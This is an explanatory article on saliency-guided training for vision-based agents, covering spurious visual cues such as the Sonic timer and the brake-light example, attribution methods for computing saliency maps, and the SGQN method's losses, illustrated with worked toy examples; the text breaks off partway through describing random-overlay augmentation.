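# Saliency-guided training of vision-based agents

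## What problem is saliency-guided training meant to solve?

Saliency-guided training is a family of machine-learning methods for agents that choose their actions from images. Such an agent uses a visual policy, a function that takes in an image and outputs an action. The function is nearly always a neural network, and the image might be a frame of a video game, a robot's view of a table or the road through a windscreen. Most of the pixels usually have no bearing on the right action, but ordinary training does nothing to stop the network from using them. Saliency-guided training uses a saliency map, which scores each pixel's importance to the decision, to train the network to rely on the pixels that matter.

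### How agents learn from images

In reinforcement learning the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation (here, an image), takes an action, and gets back a reward, which is a single number. Textbooks describe the setting as a Markov decision process: a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return,

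$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ sits slightly below 1 (0.99, say) and makes later rewards count for less.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms use the Q-value to find a good policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. A network can learn to estimate this from experience. Its estimate for the current step should equal the reward just received plus the discount factor $\gamma$ times its estimate for the next step, and training reduces the difference between the two sides.

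Many experiments on saliency guidance build on soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*. It trains a critic, which estimates Q-values, and an actor, which picks actions that the critic rates highly. Both learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that the algorithm can reuse. The "soft" part is a bonus for randomness. At each step, the objective adds $\alpha\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))$, the policy's entropy times a weight $\alpha$, to the reward, so the agent keeps trying different actions instead of settling early on one.

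A vision-based agent has only pixels to learn from, which makes learning harder than if it knew the state. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) uses three consecutive colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels as input, or 63,504 numbers for every decision. The reward is a single number that doesn't indicate which of those inputs were worth using.

Behaviour cloning does without the reward. An expert, often a person, performs the task while a recorder stores $N$ pairs of observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$, and the network learns to predict the action from the observation. The loss is just the average prediction error,

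$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\pi(o_i),a_i),$$

where $\ell$ is typically cross-entropy for discrete actions such as button presses and squared error for continuous ones such as a steering angle. This is ordinary supervised learning, and with careful engineering it often works. Its weak point is what de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe as a fundamental problem of imitation: distributional shift. The expert's actions produced the training images, but at test time the network's own actions produce them. A habit that costs nothing on the expert's recordings can be ruinous once the network is in control.

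### The scoreboard and the brake light

In the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, a character runs to the right through side-scrolling levels. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 of these levels, with a reward for horizontal progress, and tested them on 11 unseen levels. The areas highlighted in the agents' saliency maps included the timer in the top left corner, clouds and background textures. The game is deterministic, so the timer reading correlates with how far the character has got, and the clouds move backwards as the character moves forwards. Both are good clues to progress in a level that the agent has practised.

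A saliency map alone would be weak evidence for this, but Song and colleagues also trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It reached a training reward of 5,000, the same level to which they had trained the agents that saw the full picture. In another experiment, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. This raised the average reward on unseen levels by around 10%, from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network architecture and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation between runs of 40. The test reward was still far below 5,000, so removing one bad cue did not make the agents good at new levels.

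Song and colleagues named the problem observational overfitting: the agent overfits to properties of the observation that are irrelevant to how the environment works underneath. They measure the damage by the generalisation gap,

$$J_{\widehat{\Theta}}(\pi)-J_{\Theta}(\pi),$$

the average reward on the training environments $\widehat{\Theta}$ minus the expected reward over the full range of environments $\Theta$.

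A toy problem from the same work illustrates why training doesn't fix this by itself. In this linear control task, which has no images, each observation has two parts. One hundred numbers encode the state in the same way in every level, and another 1,000 encode the same state through a random matrix that differs from level to level. Within a single level, a policy can perform equally well using either part or any blend of the two, so the training signal doesn't favor the part that carries over to other levels. For a one-step version of the task, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent leaves the policy partly dependent on the level-specific inputs. In their experiments, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of these inputs, though adding layers or width to the network narrowed it. If something similar holds for images, where most pixels tend to be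 irrelevant, agents trained on them are likely to generalize poorly.

Behaviour cloning has its own version of the problem. In the standard example, from De Haan and colleagues, two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A gets the full image, including the windscreen and dashboard, while network B gets the same image with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training error, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learnt to brake when the light is on. A stop lasts many frames and the light is on in nearly all of them, so braking whenever the light is on matches the recordings almost every time. When A drives, nobody presses the brake to begin with, so the light stays off and the car keeps going.

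Causal confusion occurs when an imitating agent uses a cue that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) attributes the correlation to a hidden common cause. For example, a hazard on the road leads to both the braking and the brake light, so the two occur together in the data. De Haan and colleagues point out that an intervention would separate them, since switching the light on by hand would not make the expert brake.

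The car example is hypothetical, but de Haan and colleagues ran experiments on several tasks, including a set of Atari games in which they printed a symbol for the previous action onto each frame. In Pong, the network with the symbol had a lower error on held-out demonstrations than the network without it, but scored worse when it played. They also reprint figures from an earlier study of driving in Grand Theft Auto V, which compared a network that received the car's past positions with one that did not. The network with the history predicted the expert better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but covered a distance of about 145 against 269. It also had more collisions, 6.49 against 3.38, though the spread on those counts is wide. The worse driver therefore did better on held-out error, which is the usual check.

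Larger models have not solved the problem. Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take a written instruction along with the camera image. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) documents that these models use viewpoint and background as shortcuts, and attributes this to the narrow range of robot demonstrations. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) also describes such models as brittle when visual conditions change. *What Matters, When?* (2026) covers imitation policies more broadly and collects reports of failures when objects or scenes change or when distractors (image content irrelevant to the task) are added.

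### From the map to the training signal

One remedy is to vary the scene during training, by recolouring it, pasting in photographs and moving the lights, until only the useful cues remain reliable. But Hansen and Wang explain that each added source of variation makes reinforcement learning harder to optimise, while too little variation fails to cover the test conditions. For robots, collecting sufficiently varied demonstrations is also expensive.

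The Sonic experiment suggests a more direct approach. Researchers read a saliency map, recognised a bad cue and covered it with a black rectangle. Saliency-guided training tries to do this automatically for every frame by finding the pixels that matter for the decision, then training the network to rely on them. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) builds on the idea that an agent which sees well can tell the decisive pixels from the rest, consistently across images. Reliance here means how much the network's output changes when those pixels are changed.

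Methods differ in where they get the map. Some use the agent itself, applying an attribution method, which computes a saliency map from a trained network using information such as its gradients. This map marks the pixels to which the current network responds most. This approach needs no human labour, but training an agent to depend on whatever it already depends on could entrench its mistakes. The Sonic agent's own map, for example, highlighted the timer. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes reasonably good maps at the start.

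The other main source of attention maps is people, either through their recorded gaze or through the places they mark in an image. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) argue that experts naturally look at what matters to their decision, though they concede that experts also get distracted. Eye tracking can therefore, they argue, capture information about causes that the recorded actions lack. A newer variant, *AutoFocus-IL* (2025), replaces the human annotator with a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together.

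The methods also use the map in different parts of the training. Here $o$ is the image, $m$ is a mask made from the map, with values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

The map can be part of the network's input, as a mask on the image ($o\odot m$) that dims or removes unimportant pixels, or as an extra channel. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) describes a robot policy whose camera image has a crosshair drawn at the gaze location. Such a policy generally needs a map at test time too, when no person is there to supply one, so the system has to predict it.

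Alternatively, the map can shape a loss on the output. The network processes the full image and the masked image, and a consistency loss penalises the difference between its two answers. For a Q-value that is

$$\big(Q(o,a)-Q(o\odot m,a)\big)^2.$$

If the Q-value moves when the supposedly unimportant pixels disappear, the network pays for it.

The remaining option is a loss on internal features. Banayeeanzade and colleagues condense the last layer of the encoder $\psi$, the convolutional layers that turn the image into features, into a single map $\phi(\psi(o))$. They then penalise the squared distance between that map and the human map $m$, $\|\phi(\psi(o))-m\|^2$. *GazeAct* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot policy's internal attention. This loss rewards high activations in the right places but doesn't measure how removing pixels changes the output, so it is a less direct way to control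 what the agent relies on than the consistency loss. Both kinds of loss apply only during training, and the finished agent can run on plain images.

These options overlap somewhat. Some methods use the gaze map to decide which internal features to switch off at random during training, so they act on features without adding a loss. But *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) groups these methods with the gaze losses, and treats networks that predict gaze and action together as a separate family.

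### The test beds

For reinforcement learning, the usual test is Hansen and Wang's DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which builds on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated physics tasks. Five of the tasks recur in this literature: making a two-legged walker walk, making it stand, swinging a pole upright by moving a cart, catching a ball on a string in a cup, and spinning a hinged body with a finger. Each episode has 1,000 steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, so scores run from 0 to 1,000. According to *dm_control* (2020), which documents the suite, a score of 1,000 is usually out of reach, but any score below 800 is clearly sub-optimal.

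The agent trains for 500,000 steps in front of one fixed background and is then tested in altered scenes without further training. In the "video easy" setting, a natural video replaces the sky behind the agent and the ground stays the same. In "video hard", the video replaces the entire background, including the ground and shadows. Two more settings randomise the colours. Hansen and Wang found that the methods they used for comparison tended to rely on features such as shadows, which may correlate with reward in training but be missing from the test.

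Unlike the Sonic timer, a fixed background stays the same throughout training, so an agent cannot use it as a clue to progress, and the test video is unfamiliar rather than misleading. Song and colleagues drew this distinction between their own set-up, where the background tracks progress, and earlier benchmarks that only change the scenery. Shadows are more like a false clue because they move with the body. Still, a high score on "video hard" is better evidence that an agent can cope with unfamiliar surroundings than that it has stopped using cues like the brake light.

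CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic by Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), is the common test bed for driving. It gives the agent camera images and takes steering, throttle and brake commands. Researchers can deliberately build a brake-light problem into it. In the "confounded" version that *AutoFocus-IL* uses, icons along the top edge of each frame depend on the action, while the traffic and the expert's driving are unchanged.

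## How does an attribution method decide which pixels matter?

An attribution method scores each pixel by how much it matters to one number that the network computes from the image, such as a Q-value. The definition of "matters" varies between methods, so two methods can rank the same pixels differently without either being wrong.

### Four pixels

Suppose an image has only four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and for one action the network computes

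$$Q=3x_1+2x_2+0.5x_3-x_4.$$

At the image $(0.2,\,1,\,1,\,1)$ this gives $Q=0.6+2+0.5-1=2.1$.

The plain gradient scores each pixel by the derivative $\partial Q/\partial x_i$, which here is $(3,\,2,\,0.5,\,-1)$. Pixel 1 comes first, because a slight change in its brightness moves $Q$ more than the same change anywhere else. Real networks aren't linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, point out that a network is approximately linear close to any given image, and the derivatives at that image play the part of the weights. They worked with image classifiers, where the number to explain is the score $S$ of a class. Their map takes the absolute value of the derivative and, at each location $(i,j)$, the largest value across the colour channels $c$:

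$$M_{ij}=\max_c\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}}\right|.$$

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i\,\partial Q/\partial x_i$. The scores become $(0.6,\,2,\,0.5,\,-1)$ and pixel 2 comes first. Setting pixels to zero gives the same ranking: blacking out pixel 1 lowers $Q$ from 2.1 to 1.5, while blacking out pixel 2 lowers it to 0.1. (The match is exact only because this network is linear.)

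Pixel 1 has a large weight but is almost black. Its gradient is large because the gradient measures how sensitive $Q$ is to a change in the pixel. Gradient times input measures how much the pixel contributes to the current score, which is little because the pixel's value is near zero.

Gradient times input looks more suitable for a training method that blacks out pixels. Yet Bertoin and colleagues build their masks from gradients without multiplying by the input, as does *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025). One argument for their choice is that gradient times input always gives a black pixel a score of zero, which is a drawback if the important object is dark.

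### When the gradient is zero

The gradient misses a pixel's effect wherever the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network, $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$. A ReLU (rectified linear unit), a standard component of neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no importance to $x$, even though it is the network's only input. Gradient times input also gives zero, because it multiplies that slope by 2.

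Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes on the way to the image. It starts from a baseline image $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, usually a black one, and fades it into the real image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example with one input and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by $x-x'=2$ gives 1, which is the whole output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They find that when the integral is approximated by a sum in practice, 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of $F(x)-F(x')$.

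For the four-pixel network with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the same scores as gradient times input. With a mid-grey baseline of 0.5, the scores change to $(-0.9,\,1,\,0.25,\,-0.5)$. They add up to $-0.15$ because the input's $Q$ is 0.15 lower than the grey image's $Q$ of 2.25. Pixel 1 now has a negative score because it is darker than grey. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is near zero, and a black image meets this condition for object recognition. The choice is less obvious for an agent, because a black frame may not have a Q-value near zero.

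The path from baseline to image is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that curved paths satisfy completeness too. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight path always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values, but they don't claim that this settles every case. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the point $(1,3)$, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, while a rival method from economics splits the credit equally. They call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

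### What guided backpropagation throws away

Software computes a gradient by passing a signal backwards through the network, from the output to the pixels, to find the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. At each ReLU, the ordinary backward pass lets the signal through if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass and blocks it otherwise.

Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, adds a second condition: the signal itself must also be positive. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out the rules side by side. With $x$ for the input to the ReLU on the forward pass, $R$ for the signal arriving from above and $\mathbb{1}$ for a function that is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, the signal that continues downwards is

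$$\text{plain gradient: }\ \mathbb{1}_{x>0}\,R\qquad\qquad\text{guided: }\ \mathbb{1}_{x>0}\,\mathbb{1}_{R>0}\,R.$$

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, which come from units whose activity lowers the score. This produces sharper pictures, as Springenberg and colleagues intended, but they note that the result is no longer a true gradient.

The difference appears in the four-pixel network if each pixel first passes through a ReLU, so that $Q=3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1)+2\,\text{ReLU}(x_2)+0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x_3)-\text{ReLU}(x_4)$. Brightness is never negative, so the ReLUs leave $Q$ unchanged for every possible image, and the plain gradient at the example image is still $(3,\,2,\,0.5,\,-1)$. Guided backpropagation gives $(3,\,2,\,0.5,\,0)$. Its map omits pixel 4, although blacking out that pixel would raise $Q$ from 2.1 to 3.1. In a deep network the signs multiply from layer to layer,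 so it is harder to predict what the map will omit, but it may still omit image content that lowers the Q-value.

Bertoin and colleagues use guided backpropagation in all their experiments and cite earlier work that found it gives good visualisations of reinforcement learning policies. Sun and colleagues describe their map as a "vanilla gradient" in one sentence and as guided backpropagation in the next, but these are different methods, as pixel 4 illustrates.

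### Grad-CAM and attention weights

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids $A^k$, one for each feature $k$ that the network has learnt to detect, and the cells of a grid still correspond to places in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight for that feature. It then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

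$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial Q}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_kA^k\Big).$$

This is roughly gradient times input, applied to features instead of pixels. Stretching $L$ to the size of the image gives a coarse saliency map. For instance, the encoder that Bertoin and colleagues use turns an 84 by 84 image into grids of 21 by 21, so each cell would cover a block of about 4 by 4 pixels. Going by the layer sizes they list, the cell's value depends on a much larger patch of 43 by 43 pixels.

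Many networks contain attention layers, but their attention weights aren't a reliable saliency map because a large weight doesn't imply a large effect. An attention layer combines features $v_j$ from different places in the image into a weighted average $\sum_j a_jv_j$, where the weights $a_j$ are positive and add up to 1. If two places have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 but feature values of 0.1 and 5, the first contributes 0.09 to the average and the second contributes 0.5. Later layers may also amplify the result or discard it.

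An attribution score covers the whole computation from pixel to output, while an attention weight describes only one step of it. Sundararajan and colleagues add that in a network with a memory, information can also bypass the attention layer. *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) computes attention maps and saliency maps separately for the same agents and checks whether they overlap.

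### Which number should the map explain?

For an image classifier, the obvious output to explain is the score of the class it picked. For an agent, it could be the Q-value of an action, the output of the policy, or the state value $V(s)$, which is the expected return from a state under the agent's policy.

The saliency map depends on which quantity is differentiated. Let the four-pixel formula be the Q-value for steering left, and let the Q-value for steering right be $3x_1+x_2$. At the example image, the Q-value is 2.1 for left and 1.6 for right. Pixel 1 has the largest gradient for either Q-value, but increasing it raises both equally, so it doesn't affect which action has the higher Q-value. The gradient of the difference between the two Q-values is $(0,\,1,\,0.5,\,-1)$.

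In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) computed separate maps for the actor and the critic of the same agents and found that the two generally highlighted very different regions. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the actor's map came to highlight the ball and paddle, while the critic's map highlighted the corner of the wall where the agent could dig a tunnel and score many points.

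Bertoin et al. and Sun et al. both explain the critic's Q-value. In soft actor-critic, the actor chooses the action, so their maps show which pixels matter for rating an action rather than for choosing it. Sun et al.'s algorithm also takes the action from the replay buffer, so it may not be the one the agent would take now. Behaviour cloning has no Q-value, so the map has to be computed from the predicted action.

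### Blurring the picture

Perturbation methods alter part of the image, run the network again and measure how much the output changes, without using a backward pass. The result depends on what replaces the original pixels. A grey square is the simplest option, but Greydanus and colleagues object that it adds new colours and edges. It might, for example, make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant.

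They blur the image instead. For a location $(i,j)$ in the current frame $I_t$, the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot(1-M)+A(I_t)\odot M,$$

where $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the frame and $M$ is a soft spot centred on $(i,j)$, close to 1 in the middle and fading to 0 with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the spot falls on the ball in Pong, the ball smears out and the network is less certain where it is. The scores for the policy and the state value are

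$$S_\pi=\tfrac12\left\|\pi_u-\pi'_u\right\|^2,\qquad S_V=\tfrac12\left(V-V'\right)^2,$$

where the primes mark outputs after the blur and $\pi_u$ is the policy's output before the final step that turns it into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues found that the maps were sharper this way than with the probabilities themselves.

The agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied see one frame at a time and carry information forward in memory. The method blurs only the latest frame, which affects what a saliency map can show. In Pong, as the ball approached, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. The researchers explain that the ball's movements are fully deterministic, so the agent hardly needs to watch it from frame to frame. Blurring the ball in one frame also leaves its earlier positions in memory.

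Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) object in *Explain Your Move* that these scores pick up features unrelated to the chosen action. They give a chess position in which White's best move is a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the estimated value of every move, so methods that measure the change in value mark it as important.

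Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), looks at relative values instead. It uses a softmax to convert the Q-values into shares that add up to 1. The share of the chosen action $\hat a$ is

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},$$

and $\Delta p$ is the fall in this share when the perturbation turns state $s$ into $s'$. SARFA also computes the shares of the remaining actions among themselves and measures how much the perturbation reshuffles them, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The final score is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and a similarity $K$:

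$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}},\qquad S=\frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

A feature needs both a high $\Delta p$ and a high $K$ to score well. In this example, an agent chooses the first of three actions, which have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0. The table compares SARFA with the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, an earlier measure that Puri and colleagues use for comparison.

| Effect of removing the feature | New Q-values | Drop in chosen Q-value | SARFA score |
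|---|---|---|---|
| Every action gets worse | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen action gets worse | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Only the second action gets better | 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

SARFA separates the first two cases, which the simple drop cannot do. $K$ should lower the score of features like the third, but it has little effect here, since the score would still be 0.33 with $K$ fixed at 1. The correction can have a larger effect when there are many alternative actions to reshuffle, as in chess. The softmax needs a list of actions, so SARFA doesn't apply directly to the continuous actions of simulated control tasks.

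Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players, who solved 72% of their puzzles with SARFA maps, 57% with no map, and 41% with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues. This shows that a map can help or mislead people, which is a separate question from whether it describes the network correctly.

### From a map to a mask

To use a map for masking, a training method has to decide which pixels to keep. Bertoin and colleagues keep a fixed fraction. If $q_\rho$ is the value that a fraction $\rho$ of the scores in the map $M$ fall below, the mask at position $j$ is

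$$M_{\rho,j}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } M_j\ge q_\rho\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\rho=0.95$, the mask keeps the 5% of pixels with the highest attribution and blacks out the rest. This value is used for the two walker tasks and the finger task, and 0.98 is used for the cart-pole and the ball in a cup, where the body takes up less of the picture. Both values were chosen by looking at a few masked images, so the method relies on a little human judgement about what matters, though it otherwise needs no annotation.

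The threshold $\rho$ can affect an agent's score. On the cart-pole task with the "video hard" backgrounds, agents trained with $\rho=0.95$ scored 457, while those trained with $\rho=0.98$ scored 569. On the ball-in-cup task, the scores were nearly the same, at 789 and 782.

Thresholding discards the size of the scores, so a pixel just above the threshold counts as much as the highest-scoring one. It also turns small differences between attribution methods into large ones. If the mask keeps one pixel out of four in the toy example, the plain gradient keeps pixel 1, and the masked image has a $Q$ of 0.6. Gradient times input keeps pixel 2, which gives a $Q$ of 2, close to the original 2.1.

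The choice of pixels also depends on whether they are ranked by signed or absolute value. When two pixels are kept, ranking gradient times input by signed value selects pixels 2 and 1, while ranking by absolute value selects pixels 2 and 4. Bertoin and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both refer to the highest values in the map, which, taken literally, leaves out pixels that strongly lower the Q-value.

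When the input is three stacked colour frames, each location has nine numbers, and the gradient gives each number its own score. These scores can be combined or kept separate. Taking the maximum over channels, as Simonyan and colleagues do for colour, would produce a single map for the whole stack. Bertoin and colleagues keep all nine channels, so their mask can preserve a location in the newest frame and remove it from the oldest. The top 5% is then about 3,175 of the 63,504 input numbers.

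Bertoin and colleagues use a hard mask of zeros and ones, but note that their method would also work with a soft mask, in which the scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They chose the hard mask because earlier work comparing the options on image classifiers favoured it.

### What a map costs

Saliency-guided training needs new maps all the time because the network keeps changing, so some attribution methods are too slow for it in practice. These methods are still practical for inspecting a finished agent, when a person can wait a minute for a good map.

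| Method | Network passes for one image |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward |
| Blur at every fifth pixel of an 80 by 80 frame | 257 forward |
| Blur at every pixel of the same frame | 6,401 forward |

Greydanus and colleagues used the grid of every fifth pixel to reduce computation. SARFA likewise needs a pass for each feature it perturbs. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) also covers RISE, which hides parts of the image with $N$ random masks, which takes $N$ passes.

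Bertoin and colleagues train on batches of 128 images. Blur maps would take 257 forward passes per image, or almost 33,000 per batch, and training involves many thousands of batches. Gradient maps take one forward and one backward pass per image.

The reported running times suggest that computing gradient maps adds little training time. On a single graphics card, plain soft actor-critic took about 5 hours per experiment. Adding a consistency loss kept the time at about 5 hours, even though that loss needs a map for every image it masks. The full method took about 15 hours because it adds a separate training phase, in which the agent learns to predict its own saliency map from altered images.

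## How can an agent be trained on its own saliency map?

Gradient maps are cheap enough for a training loop to compute a fresh one for every image in a batch. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, used such maps to train classifiers. They wanted saliency maps with less visual noise, and instead of designing another attribution method they changed the training, so that the existing methods would give cleaner maps. For each training image $X$, their procedure computes the gradient, overwrites the $k$ pixels with the lowest gradients with random values, and runs the network again on the altered image $\widetilde{X}$. The network $f$ then trains on

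$$\mathcal{L}(f(X),y)+\lambda D_{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\widetilde{X})\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification error for the correct label $y$. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outputs for the two images, which raises the loss if the network still depends on the low-gradient pixels. A weight of $\lambda=1$ worked well in all the experiments.

To check the maps, Ismail and colleagues deleted the top-ranked pixels and measured how far accuracy fell. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it fell faster after saliency-guided training than after ordinary training, so the top-ranked pixels mattered more to the network. MNIST was the only image set they tested this way, because its background is black and a blacked-out pixel looks normal there. Deleting pixels from a photograph creates an image unlike anything in the training data, and accuracy may drop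 for that reason alone. On synthetic time series, saliency-guided training improved a convolutional network's maps on eleven of twelve scores, but it made the maps of a transformer (a network built from attention layers) worse on nine.

The procedure also needs twice the memory and much more time. Training a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, normally took 118 passes through the data at about 24 seconds each. With saliency guidance, it took 124 passes at 75 seconds each, roughly three times as long in total.

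In 2022, Bertoin and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning with saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN). They used the map to help the agent behave better in scenes it had never encountered, whereas Ismail and colleagues had wanted to improve a classifier's maps without reducing its accuracy.

### What SGQN adds to the agent

The starting point is a soft actor-critic agent whose actor and critic share one encoder, a stack of 11 convolutional layers. The encoder turns the 63,504 input numbers into 14,112 features. The actor and the critic each compress these features to 100 numbers and run them through three more layers, which output an action in the actor and a Q-value in the critic.

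SGQN adds a decoder, $M_\theta$, which learns to predict which input numbers the critic's own saliency map ranks highest. Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The decoder expands the critic's 100 numbers into a grid of 21 by 21, then 42 by 42, then 84 by 84. The final output is the same size as the input, with nine values for every location.

There are also two new losses. The consistency loss acts on the critic and uses the saliency mask directly. The mask-prediction loss trains the decoder, and through it the encoder.

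### The consistency loss

SGQN applies the consistency loss to the critic, using the thresholded guided-backpropagation map $M_\rho$ as the mask on the frames $o$:

$$L_C=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(o,a)-Q(o\odot M_\rho,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The critic's training loss is $L_Q+\lambda L_C$, where $L_Q$ is the usual critic loss and $L_C$ is the consistency loss. Without $L_Q$, a useless critic that produced the same output for every image would have zero loss.

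SGQN uses a squared difference where the classifier version uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because a Q-value is a single number and not a set of probabilities. It also turns the dropped pixels black instead of giving them random values. Bertoin and colleagues name three settings that SGQN adds to soft actor-critic (the threshold $\rho$, the type of image alteration and how often the decoder trains), but their list of settings has no value for $\lambda$, the weight of the new loss.

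### The four pixels again

The toy critic $Q=3x_1+2x_2+0.5x_3-x_4$ illustrates the consistency loss. This example is not from Bertoin and colleagues. Suppose the mask keeps the two pixels with the highest gradients, pixels 1 and 2. At the image $(0.2,\,1,\,1,\,1)$, the full image gives $Q=2.1$ and the masked image gives $Q=0.6+2=2.6$, so the loss is $(2.1-2.6)^2=0.25$.

Pixels 1 and 2 contribute the same amount to both Q-values, so they cancel. All that remains is the contribution of the dropped pixels,

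$$d=w_3x_3+w_4x_4=0.5-1=-0.5,$$

and the loss is $d^2$. With the mask held fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to each dropped weight is $2dx_i=-1$. One gradient step of size 0.1 therefore adds 0.1 to both weights. They move from 0.5 and $-1$ to 0.6 and $-0.9$, and the loss falls from 0.25 to $(-0.3)^2=0.09$.

But the weight on pixel 3 has increased. If the steps continue, the weights approach 0.75 and $-0.75$ and the loss approaches zero, but the critic still uses both pixels it was supposed to ignore. Blacking out pixel 3 alone would then change $Q$ by 0.75, compared with 0.5 before training.

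If the background changes, pixels 3 and 4 can have any brightness between 0 and 1. Before training, these two pixels could shift $Q$ by anything from $-1$ to 0.5, and after training by anything from $-0.75$ to 0.75. Both ranges are 1.5 wide, so the critic is no less sensitive to the background, even though the consistency loss has fallen to zero.

This happens because one fixed background gives only one equation, $w_3+w_4=0$, for two unknown weights. The loss drives the sum of the dropped contributions to zero, but each contribution can be nonzero if the others cancel it. A second image with $x_3=1$ and $x_4=0$ would add the equation $w_3=0$, and then both weights would have to be zero. With thousands of background pixels, it would take many different images to determine every weight.

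Actual training frames vary more than this, because the body moves and covers different parts of the background, and the mask changes from frame to frame. A deep network also can't adjust the weight of a single pixel alone. But the backdrop in the training scene stays the same for all 500,000 steps, and SGQN applies the consistency loss only to unaltered frames, so some of this cancelling plausibly still happens in a real agent. Any varied scenery has to come from a source other than the training scene.

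### Predicting the mask through a photograph

In SGQN it comes from the mask-prediction loss, which uses an image alteration called random overlay. Hansen and Wang introduced it along with their benchmark. It blends the observation with an unrelated photograph $\varepsilon$:

$$\tau(o)=(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha\,\varepsilon.$$

The photographs come from Places, a dataset of 1.8 million scenes, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The result looks like a double exposure, with the walker faintly visible over a street or a forest.

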